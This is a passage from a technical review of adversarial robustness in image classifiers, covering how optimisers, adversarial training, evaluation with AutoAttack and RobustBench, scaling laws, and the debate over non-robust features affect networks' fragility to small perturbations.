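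### Plain and adaptive optimisers

Plain gradient descent multiplies every weight's gradient by the same step size. Adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as those with large ones. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) analyses a simplified version of these methods called sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses only the sign of its gradient to set the direction.

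A small example shows how the choice of optimiser can matter. A linear model receives one strong input, s, and 100 faint inputs, each equal to 0.01s, and has to output s. Plain gradient descent starting from zero gives the strong input a weight of 0.99 and each faint input a weight of 0.0099. Sign gradient descent gives all 101 inputs a weight of 0.5. Both models fit every example exactly. To bring an output of 1 down to zero, an attacker needs to change the inputs by a Euclidean distance of 1.0 for the first model but only 0.2 for the second. In the maximum norm, the figures are 0.5 and 0.02.

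Ma and colleagues study linear regression on signals in which some frequencies never vary. Plain gradient descent leaves the weights on those frequencies at their starting values, while sign gradient descent can make them larger. They show that in a problem with three inputs, sign gradient descent ends with a higher worst-case error than plain gradient descent, though both methods reach an ordinary error close to zero.

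In *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Khoury (2019) analyses a problem where the difference in robustness between plain and adaptive methods grows with the size of the training set. One input value equals the label, and two others are always 1. Each positive training example also has one value that is zero for all other examples, and each negative example has five. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, plain methods produce a classifier that withstands Euclidean changes of about 1 and maximum-norm changes of about 0.25. Adaptive methods give weights of equal size to all 263 values that are ever non-zero, and their classifier withstands only about 0.2 and 0.01, respectively. However, it labels every new input as positive, so its robustness figures apply only to positive inputs, and the two classifiers are not equally accurate.

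Real networks provide a fairer comparison. Ma and colleagues trained networks on seven datasets with Adam, RMSProp and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on small batches. Clean accuracy was similar for all three, but SGD gave the highest accuracy on every dataset under Gaussian noise and under strong attacks in the Euclidean and maximum norms. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over these disturbances was 63.2% with SGD, 57.7% with Adam and 56.5% with RMSProp. On MNIST it was 78.0%, 65.6% and 63.5% respectively. The attacks must have used much smaller perturbations than the usual limit of 8/255, at which a standard CIFAR-10 network gets almost nothing right.

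Their explanation is close to the popular argument about training. When they removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, either those with the highest frequencies or the weakest ones, accuracy on the original test images hardly fell. They argue that a network must learn to use the information that identifies the class, but that the loss does little to control how it uses the rest. To test this, they added random noise of the same length to one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band affected all three kinds of network about equally. As the frequency rose, the noise soon stopped affecting the networks trained with SGD, but those trained with Adam and RMSProp remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in some of the higher bands.

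This is good evidence that the optimiser affects how a network responds to random noise in those bands. It doesn't show that the high frequencies are irrelevant to the label, because they may repeat information found at low frequencies. If they do, the network's sensitivity to them could come from features that predict the label.

*Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2024) also attributes the difference to how strongly each network can magnify a change in its input. Its upper bounds on this magnification were lowest for SGD on all seven datasets, but they predict the size of the difference poorly. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was only 4% higher than SGD's, yet its average accuracy under the disturbances was ten points lower. On CIFAR-10, RMSProp's bound was 41% higher than SGD's, but its accuracy was only seven points lower.

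Khoury's experiments give much less support to the idea that plain methods produce more robust networks. The table shows robust accuracy after standard training, averaged over perturbation sizes from zero to a fixed maximum. With momentum, each step also continues part of the previous one. Adagrad is another adaptive method.

| Optimiser | MNIST, maximum norm | MNIST, Euclidean | CIFAR-10, maximum norm | CIFAR-10, Euclidean |
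|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| RMSProp | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Adagrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

A plain method was the most robust in two of the four comparisons, and an adaptive method was in the other two. The clearest difference was on MNIST at a maximum-norm perturbation of 0.2, where RMSProp had 22% robust accuracy and Adam had 7%. Khoury concludes that plain methods are consistently more robust, but this depends on also counting networks trained on worst-case perturbations.

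The two studies chose their settings differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues tried many step sizes for each optimiser and kept the network with the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation images. Khoury kept the settings that gave the most robust network. SGD's advantage may therefore depend partly on which step size gives the best accuracy on unperturbed images, not only on its update rule. Someone who tunes for accuracy alone, as most people do, would still see the advantage that Ma and colleagues found.

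These comparisons support part of the middle version of the claim. With the same data, loss and network design, different optimisers reach solutions with similar accuracy but different robustness, so the loss does not fully determine robustness. But plain gradient descent, which the theorems show produces fragile two-layer networks, often produces more robust networks in these comparisons than its common replacements do. None of the optimisers comes close to making a standard CIFAR-10 network robust.

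Changing the objective made a much larger difference in Khoury's experiments. On CIFAR-10, training on worst-case perturbations raised the maximum-norm scores from 0.02–0.06 to 0.22–0.26. The optimiser still mattered after that change. At a perturbation size of 8/255, robust accuracy was 45% for the network trained with SGD and momentum and 34% for the one trained with RMSProp.

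## Experiments that train on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss directly, so it should remove the fragility if the strong version of the claim is right. On CIFAR-10, it has raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 from zero to about 75%. The remaining 25 points could mean that the strong version is wrong, that training has not fully minimised the worst-case loss, or that the designer chose the wrong set of perturbations.

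### The two parts of each training step

The robust objective contains a maximum inside a minimum, so each training step begins with an attack. For each image x in a batch, the computer picks a random perturbation δ within the limit ε and improves it several times by projected gradient descent:

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big)\Big)$$

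Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping keeps the total change within the limit. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. If a red value is 120 and the random start puts it at 117, seven upward steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125, 127, 128 and 128.

The computer then holds the perturbations fixed and moves the weights to lower the loss on the B attacked images in the batch, with a step size η:

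$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta-\eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Training then computes a new attack for the next batch, using the updated weights. An attack of k steps makes training require about k + 1 times as much computation.

This update treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and a single perturbation is worst. The gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient with that perturbation held fixed. A small change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but the perturbation already maximised the loss, so the shift affects the loss much less than the change in the weights does. If two perturbations tie for worst, lowering the loss at one can raise it at the other.

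Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. ReLU neurons put kinks in the loss, and the search may stop at a local maximum rather than the highest point within the limit. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations in which that local maximum is the highest point, so the update still makes progress against the perturbation that the search found.

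They also checked how much the starting point matters by running the search from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The searches ended at perturbations that were far apart, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that one search is usually about as good as another, although it cannot rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that the gradients do not lead to.

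### The first results, and what a weak search does

The table gives Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for one network design, trained in three ways and tested with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The one-step attack moves every pixel value by the full limit at once, in the direction of its gradient.

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | 7 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
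| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On seven-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training on seven-step attacks removed much of the fragility but lowered clean accuracy by eight percentage points. Training on one-step attacks did not reduce it. The resulting network was more accurate on images with a one-step perturbation than on unperturbed ones, because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

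The failure of one-step training does not count against the strong version, because training minimized a poor estimate of the worst-case loss, and the worst-case loss itself stayed high throughout. The estimate is often good enough for smaller perturbations, since the loss is close to linear over short distances.

Researchers are still trying to make one-step training reliable because it takes little compute. It can appear to work for a while and then collapse, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that plain one-step training at 12/255 ended with 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, while a modified version kept 32.13% robust accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a stronger fast method collapsed in half of its runs at 8/255. With an added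 safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and an 18-layer network reached 50.45% robust accuracy.

The size of the network matters too. A narrower version of the network in the table reached 43.7% accuracy against the 20-step attack, and its clean accuracy fell to 79.4%. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave every digit the same label when trained on strong attacks, although standard training would have made them accurate. The premise that some setting of the weights is both accurate and robust seems to be false for such networks.

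### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

An attack can fail because no allowed perturbation would fool the network or because the search missed one that would. In the table, the robust network's accuracy falls from 56.1% to 45.8% as the attack takes more steps. RobustBench, which uses a stronger evaluation, lists a network from the same work at 44.04% accuracy under attack.

More steps do not help if the attack cannot get useful gradients from the network. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes this as gradient masking. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows gradients makes no progress. But a change of 8/255 can still push many pixels across a rounding threshold and change the network's answer.

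*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, reduces both problems by combining four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss, while the other uses a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays informative when a network is extremely confident. The third attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, so hidden gradients do not stop it. The settings are fixed, so researchers cannot choose, even by accident, ones that make their own defence look stronger.

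A network's measured robust accuracy can differ greatly between attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network had 51.31% robust accuracy against 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.43% against AutoAttack.

AutoAttack also misses errors in some unusual defences. RobustBench therefore accepts attacks designed for a particular defence and records the lowest robust accuracy found. Such attacks lowered one network's robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20% and another's from 18.50% to 7.40%. MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal responses, appeared to raise the top entry's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack then reduced the modified network's figure to 73.10%, below the original's. Other attacks have lowered AutoAttack's figure by less than 0.2 percentage points for networks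 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that rely on adversarial training alone.

### Current records

The top entry on RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). But Bunzel notes in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

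*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result that the leaderboard does not list. Its vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into small patches and learns how they relate, has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, held nearly all earlier records.

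Progress on harder datasets has been slower. On CIFAR-100, the top entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, and the vision transformer reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, where perturbations are usually limited to only 4/255, the best robust accuracy Bunzel reports against AutoAttack is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy.

### What data, size and computation add

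Most of the recent gains come from training on synthetic images, which a separate generative model produces to resemble CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues varied the share of these images and kept the rest of the training the same. Trained on only the original images, their smaller transformer had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy against 40 steps of projected gradient descent. When 90% of the images were synthetic, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and robust accuracy to 73.77%.

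Larger networks and longer training added less. In the next table, one "pass" is training on as many images as the original training set contains, and robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack.

| Transformer | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

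Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far such gains can go. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, in which N is the number of weights and D the number of training images:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

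The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The constant E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited in size. (The loss here also includes a term for clean images.) Poorer synthetic images raise both B and E, so low-quality data limit the result no matter how many images are used.

The fit suggests that weights and images should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the best choice is about nine times the weights and eleven times the images. The previous record holder's network, with 267 million weights, was too large and was trained on too few images. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

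The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect data and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading processors. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

This is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, and it depends on the chosen formula. The researchers also fitted a simple power law that has no constant E and so no floor. At 10²⁵ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50 on one dataset, while the two formulas with a floor predict 0.61 and 0.63. The laws also describe only WideResNets. The vision transformer's gain of 1.3 points over the best WideResNet is far too small to test a ceiling near 90%, but it suggests that a different design may change the compute needed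 to reach it.

As text classifiers get larger, the computation needed to make them robust grows more slowly than the computation needed for their original training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The target was a success rate below 10% for an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens. The computation needed to reach it grew roughly as the 0.6th power of the model's size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much, while its original training takes ten times as much. When the classifiers trained on a weaker attack instead, none reached the target.

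### People on the same images

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether some of the attacked images no longer looked like their labels. Three team members classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average they were right about 64% of the time, well below their accuracy on the same images before the attack. If they had classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

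This is close to the predicted ceiling for networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues suggest the same explanation for both. Changing every pixel value in a tiny picture by up to 8/255 can erase the object or turn it into something else, so a classifier that gave the original label would be wrong about what the picture now shows. They judged 727 of the images invalid because too few human viewers, or GPT-4, could still recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, most human viewers made the same mistake as the network.

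The human figure is uncertain because it rests on three people who were not independent of the study. It is also a high estimate, because it assumes a perfect score on the easier images and because the attack targeted the network rather than the viewers. An attack computed to fool a particular person might lower it considerably.

Invalid images do not explain why the network does worse than people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and human accuracy rose from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. The predicted ceiling may therefore reflect a badly chosen set of perturbations, but most of the gap between the network's accuracy and that ceiling is real fragility.

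### Robust on training images, fragile on new ones

Mądry and colleagues report that the network in the first table classified 100% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 45.8% of the test images. Standard training also fits nearly every training image, but its accuracy drops only about five percentage points on new ones. Training on perturbed images had found weights that resisted the attack on the training images, at least the attack used in training, but that robustness did not extend to more than half of the test images.

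Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training longer to fit the training set can seriously harm robustness on new images, an effect now known as robust overfitting. It appeared on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and under both the maximum and Euclidean norms. Stopping training early matched the gains of virtually all the improved algorithms proposed by then. No other standard remedy for overfitting, used alone, did much better than early stopping. RobustBench lists a network from this work at 53.42% robust accuracy, nine points above that of Mądry and colleagues, though it is also larger.

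Robust overfitting is the clearest evidence against the simplest form of the strong version, in which the designer changes only the objective. Past a certain point, as the worst-case loss on the training images falls, robustness on new images falls too. One possible reason is that robust classification can require many more examples than standard classification, as Schmidt and colleagues proved.

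Synthetic data greatly reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping, and their transformers kept improving with longer training. The generative model had learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so those images contained enough information for a much more robust classifier than adversarial training had produced by using them directly. A shortage of examples therefore cannot fully explain the early results, and how training used the examples also mattered.

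In most of the runs behind the scaling laws, each synthetic image appeared only once, so the network had little chance to memorise any of them. It was still far from fully robust. Some of the remaining error must come from limited network size or training, or from differences between synthetic and real images. If so, the robust objective has not yet reached its minimum, and the strong version remains open for larger networks and better data.

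### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of the same design after standard training. Bunzel collected published figures to make this comparison for 186 robust networks on RobustBench. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy. The last column includes only networks for which Bunzel found a standard-training result for exactly the same design.

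| Dataset and limit | All matched networks | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

These averages include many early networks. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, a few points below the 95% to 96% typical of the same designs after standard training. The comparison is rough because the standard results come from different papers with different training settings.

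The loss of clean accuracy would count against the strong version if accuracy and robustness conflicted on real photographs, as they do in the weak-features problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that they don't. Between the first network of Mądry and colleagues and the transformer of Wu and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 95.76% and robust accuracy rose by about 30 points. Much of the early loss must therefore have come from the limits of the data and the networks.

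Wu and colleagues also measured the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy within a single design. They used TRADES, a version of the robust objective that adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty, weighted by a number β, for changing the answer under attack. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% with almost no gain in robust accuracy, which stayed between 70.69% and 71.31% and was highest at β = 3.

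Robustness and standard accuracy may still conflict to some extent. Training for robustness still lowers standard accuracy by a large amount on CIFAR-100. Nobody has trained a network that is close to fully robust, so we don't know how much standard accuracy would be lost in gaining the last 25 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Perturbations outside the training set

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist only the perturbations that the designer allows. If each pixel value may change by at most 8/255, a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values is allowed, and its Euclidean length is 1.74. A change of 64/255 to only four values is not allowed, although its length is only 0.5. A network can therefore withstand long perturbations spread over the whole picture and fail against much shorter ones that affect a few pixels.

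Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks on perturbations larger than those used in training, or measured differently. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 89.3% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit used in training, and dropped sharply just beyond it. The network rounds pixels to black or white, which cancels changes up to about that size but does little against larger ones. When perturbations were limited by their Euclidean length instead, accuracy seemed to stay good up to a length of 4.5. But that figure may be too high, because the attack relied on gradients and the rounding makes many of them zero.

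*Auto-ART* (2026) took ten networks from RobustBench's 8/255 leaderboard and tested them under three norms, including one that limits the sum of all the changes. It reports that testing under several norms exposes failures that testing under one misses. Training on worst-case perturbations also does not always protect against harmless-looking changes that no attacker chose, such as the reduced contrast in Ford and colleagues' experiments.

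Failures of this kind limit the scope of the strong version, but they do not show that robust optimisation fails at its own task, since the objective never covered those changes. To remove the fragility that people care about, the designer would need a set containing every change that a person would ignore and no change that alters what the picture shows. The usual limit does not define such a set, because it excludes small changes concentrated in a few pixels and includes some that turn one animal into another.

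## Experiments that change the data and keep the training method

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used standard training on edited CIFAR-10 images, rather than changing the objective as adversarial training does. They found that the editing alone could make a network more robust. They also found that a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs when adversarial perturbations are the only useful signal in its training data, which is hard to explain if those perturbations only exploit accidents of training.

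### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One example would be a function that measures how furry the picture looks. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true under the worst permitted perturbation:

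$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the condition on the right is a non-robust feature. In the linear problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the weak inputs is a non-robust feature, and a classifier trained in the standard way relies on it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that photographs contain many non-robust features that people cannot see, and that adversarial examples work by reversing them.

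### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

To test this, they first trained a 50-layer network adversarially, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 could change every value in the picture by 2.3 on the scale from 0 to 255.

They then rebuilt each training image. To rebuild a picture of a cat, for example, they started from another training image chosen at random, perhaps of a truck. Over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, they adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer, g, responded to it almost as it did to the cat:

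$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

They labeled the result, $x_r$, "cat". Because the starting image was unrelated to the cat, any feature that the robust network doesn't use should be uncorrelated with the new label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary test images. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using a standard network instead of the robust one.

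| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

The new network became fairly robust without training on any attacked images. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the rebuilt images do not merely encode the first network's weights. Still, much of the robustness was lost. In a version that started from random noise, robust accuracy against attacks of length 0.25 was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary ones.

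The experiment also still relies on the robust objective at an earlier step, because an adversarially trained network determined which features the rebuilt images would keep.

### Images with the wrong label

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues left only non-robust features to learn from. They chose a wrong class for each training image and perturbed the image, again by at most 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the image with that class. In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In another they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". To a person, both training sets look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

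New networks were trained on these images and tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The network trained with random labels scored 63.3%, and the one trained with shifted labels scored 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, where the perturbations had a length of up to 3, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The result with shifted labels is more surprising, because a network that learned from visible shapes would call every cat in the test set a deer. A network that answers correctly must have learned from the perturbations. The linear problem with one strong input and 10,000 weak ones shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker shifts every weak input by 0.06 against the label and then reverses the label. The weak inputs now predict the new label exactly as well as they predicted the old one, while the strong input matches it only 5% of the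 time. The best classifier for these altered data relies mostly on the weak inputs and treats the strong one as evidence for the opposite class. It is still 99.4% accurate on ordinary data.

A control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to compute the perturbations, the new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted labels, so it had learned the visible shapes. When a standard network computed them, the scores were 43.7% and 16.2%.

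Robust features may explain part of the result with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Random labels make the feature useless, but moving it slightly towards the assigned class makes it slightly informative again. Gabriel Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set after training with random labels, but only 6.81% after training with shifted labels. The 43.7% result with shifted labels is therefore better evidence than the higher figure with random labels.

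The learned patterns also seem to hold beyond one test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, the networks trained with random labels scored 55%, and those trained with shifted labels scored 44%. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes that the features behind adversarial sensitivity are not just noise in a particular training set. It suggests that people may miss these features because human vision is less acute, or because the patterns are spread across the whole picture.

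Nakkiran points out that if someone perturbs every cat in a training set towards "deer" but keeps the correct label, "cat", then by the same logic a network trained on that set learns to attach the label "cat" to the features of deer. Imperceptible changes to correctly labelled images could therefore make a network give 43.7% of new photographs the label of a neighbouring class.

### Refutation or restatement

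These results contradict one form of the training explanation, in which the attacker's directions are simply ones that training left unconstrained. The network's fragile patterns help it classify new photographs, unlike the quirks in the hasty programmer's code in Davis's essay, which have no bearing on the task.

Davis makes this objection in another LessWrong piece, the fictional dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players*. One character repeats Yudkowsky's prediction of "weird squiggles". The other, Simplicia, objects to treating adversarial examples as "defects of a primitive optimization paradigm", because they often correspond to features that the network uses and that predict the label. If so, Simplicia argues, there is more reason to hope that adversarial training will fix the problem than if squiggles were an inevitable result of conventional methods.

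In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their replies to published comments on their work, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that neither stochastic gradient descent nor any other standard component of training produces fragile networks regardless of the data, because standard training on the rebuilt images gave a fairly robust network. But they also deny that the data are the only cause, since a dataset may contain non-robust features that only some kinds of network can learn.

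The weak version of the claim still holds. A loss that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using patterns that are accurate but fragile. Ilyas and colleagues themselves call adversarial vulnerability a consequence of the dominant way of training classifiers. On this point, their theory is the same as the training explanation, with an added account of what the optimiser finds.

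The middle version depends on whether a network could avoid these patterns without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two inputs that both predict the label. Many straight boundaries separate the classes perfectly, and one of them is also perfectly robust, so robustness requires no loss of accuracy here. Training with any standard loss still leads to a different boundary, because the loss rewards using both inputs, while robust training ignores the fragile one. For photographs, nobody knows how much accuracy a network would have to give up.

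They also analyse two normally distributed classes with opposite means, ±μ, and a separate variance σᵢ² for each input. The most accurate classifier gives input i the weight μᵢ/σᵢ². It can therefore depend heavily on an input that barely varies, and a small change to that input can flip the answer. For a slightly relaxed form of robust training under a Euclidean limit, they prove that the trained model has the correct means but replaces each variance σ² with

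$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where λ falls as the permitted attack grows. If 1/λ is 0.01, a variance of 1 becomes 1.02, while a variance of 0.0001 becomes 0.011, which reduces the weight on the nearly constant input by a factor of about 110. The formula always adds between 1/λ and 2/λ to the variance. Independent random noise adds the same amount to every variance, so in this model it would do nearly the same job as worst-case training. This depends on the Euclidean limit, since under the maximum norm strong random noise made the classifier in the weak-features problem more fragile.

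The training task also affects which fragile patterns a network learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared ordinary classification with three tasks that need no labels: matching two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images using each task, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal responses. Accuracy was always at least 79% of what the original images gave when the images were rebuilt from a robust network, but fell as low as 31% when they were rebuilt from a standard one.

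Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of three designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained on different tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and not truly useful. This seems too strong, because the features predict the labels of new photographs. Still, every comparison used the same photographs, so a theory that attributes fragility entirely to the data cannot explain why the shared weaknesses changed with the task.

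### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran argued that whether adversarial examples contain useful features depends on how the attacker finds them. The standard attack follows the gradient towards the target class and may add real features of that class. For instance, an attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

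To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. The attack then looked for a perturbation δ that fools the target network f into answering t while the other networks, fᵢ, still give the correct answer y:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The table compares this attack with the standard one. The last two columns give the accuracy of new networks trained on the perturbed images with shifted labels.

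| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a freshly trained network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

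Nakkiran's perturbations almost never fooled a network outside the ensemble. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned to match the visible shapes to their shifted labels, as a person would, and learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Nakkiran calls such adversarial examples bugs, like those on the black and white squares.

Even with the standard attack in the maximum norm, the new network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often than the correct ones, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse. So networks do not always follow non-robust features when visible features indicate a different label.

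Engstrom and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and they saw Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer. In their experiments, the network designs that learned most from the images with shifted labels were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples. Perturbations that don't transfer, and that networks don't learn from, fit the same pattern.

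In another comment, Goh raised a difficulty with the definition of a non-robust feature. A robust feature plus a large multiple of some direction in which photographs never vary is useful and fragile, so it satisfies the definition, but only the robust part makes it useful, and its fragility comes from a bug. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such mixtures cannot explain their results, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained with shifted labels would then associate the robust part with the wrong class.

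The bugs fit the training explanation better. Networks of the same design, trained on the same images, do not share these bugs, so neither the data nor the design alone can determine them. They seem to depend on randomness in training, as the comparison with hasty programming would suggest.

### How often attacks use each kind

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how far an attack relies on features that other networks share. They trained the network under attack and then four copies from different random starting weights. For each successful adversarial example, they averaged the copies' answers on the original and perturbed images and calculated the distance between the two averages. They divided this distance by the typical distance between unperturbed images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the copies respond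 as if the image had changed class, and a score near 0 means that the attack exploits a bug in one network.

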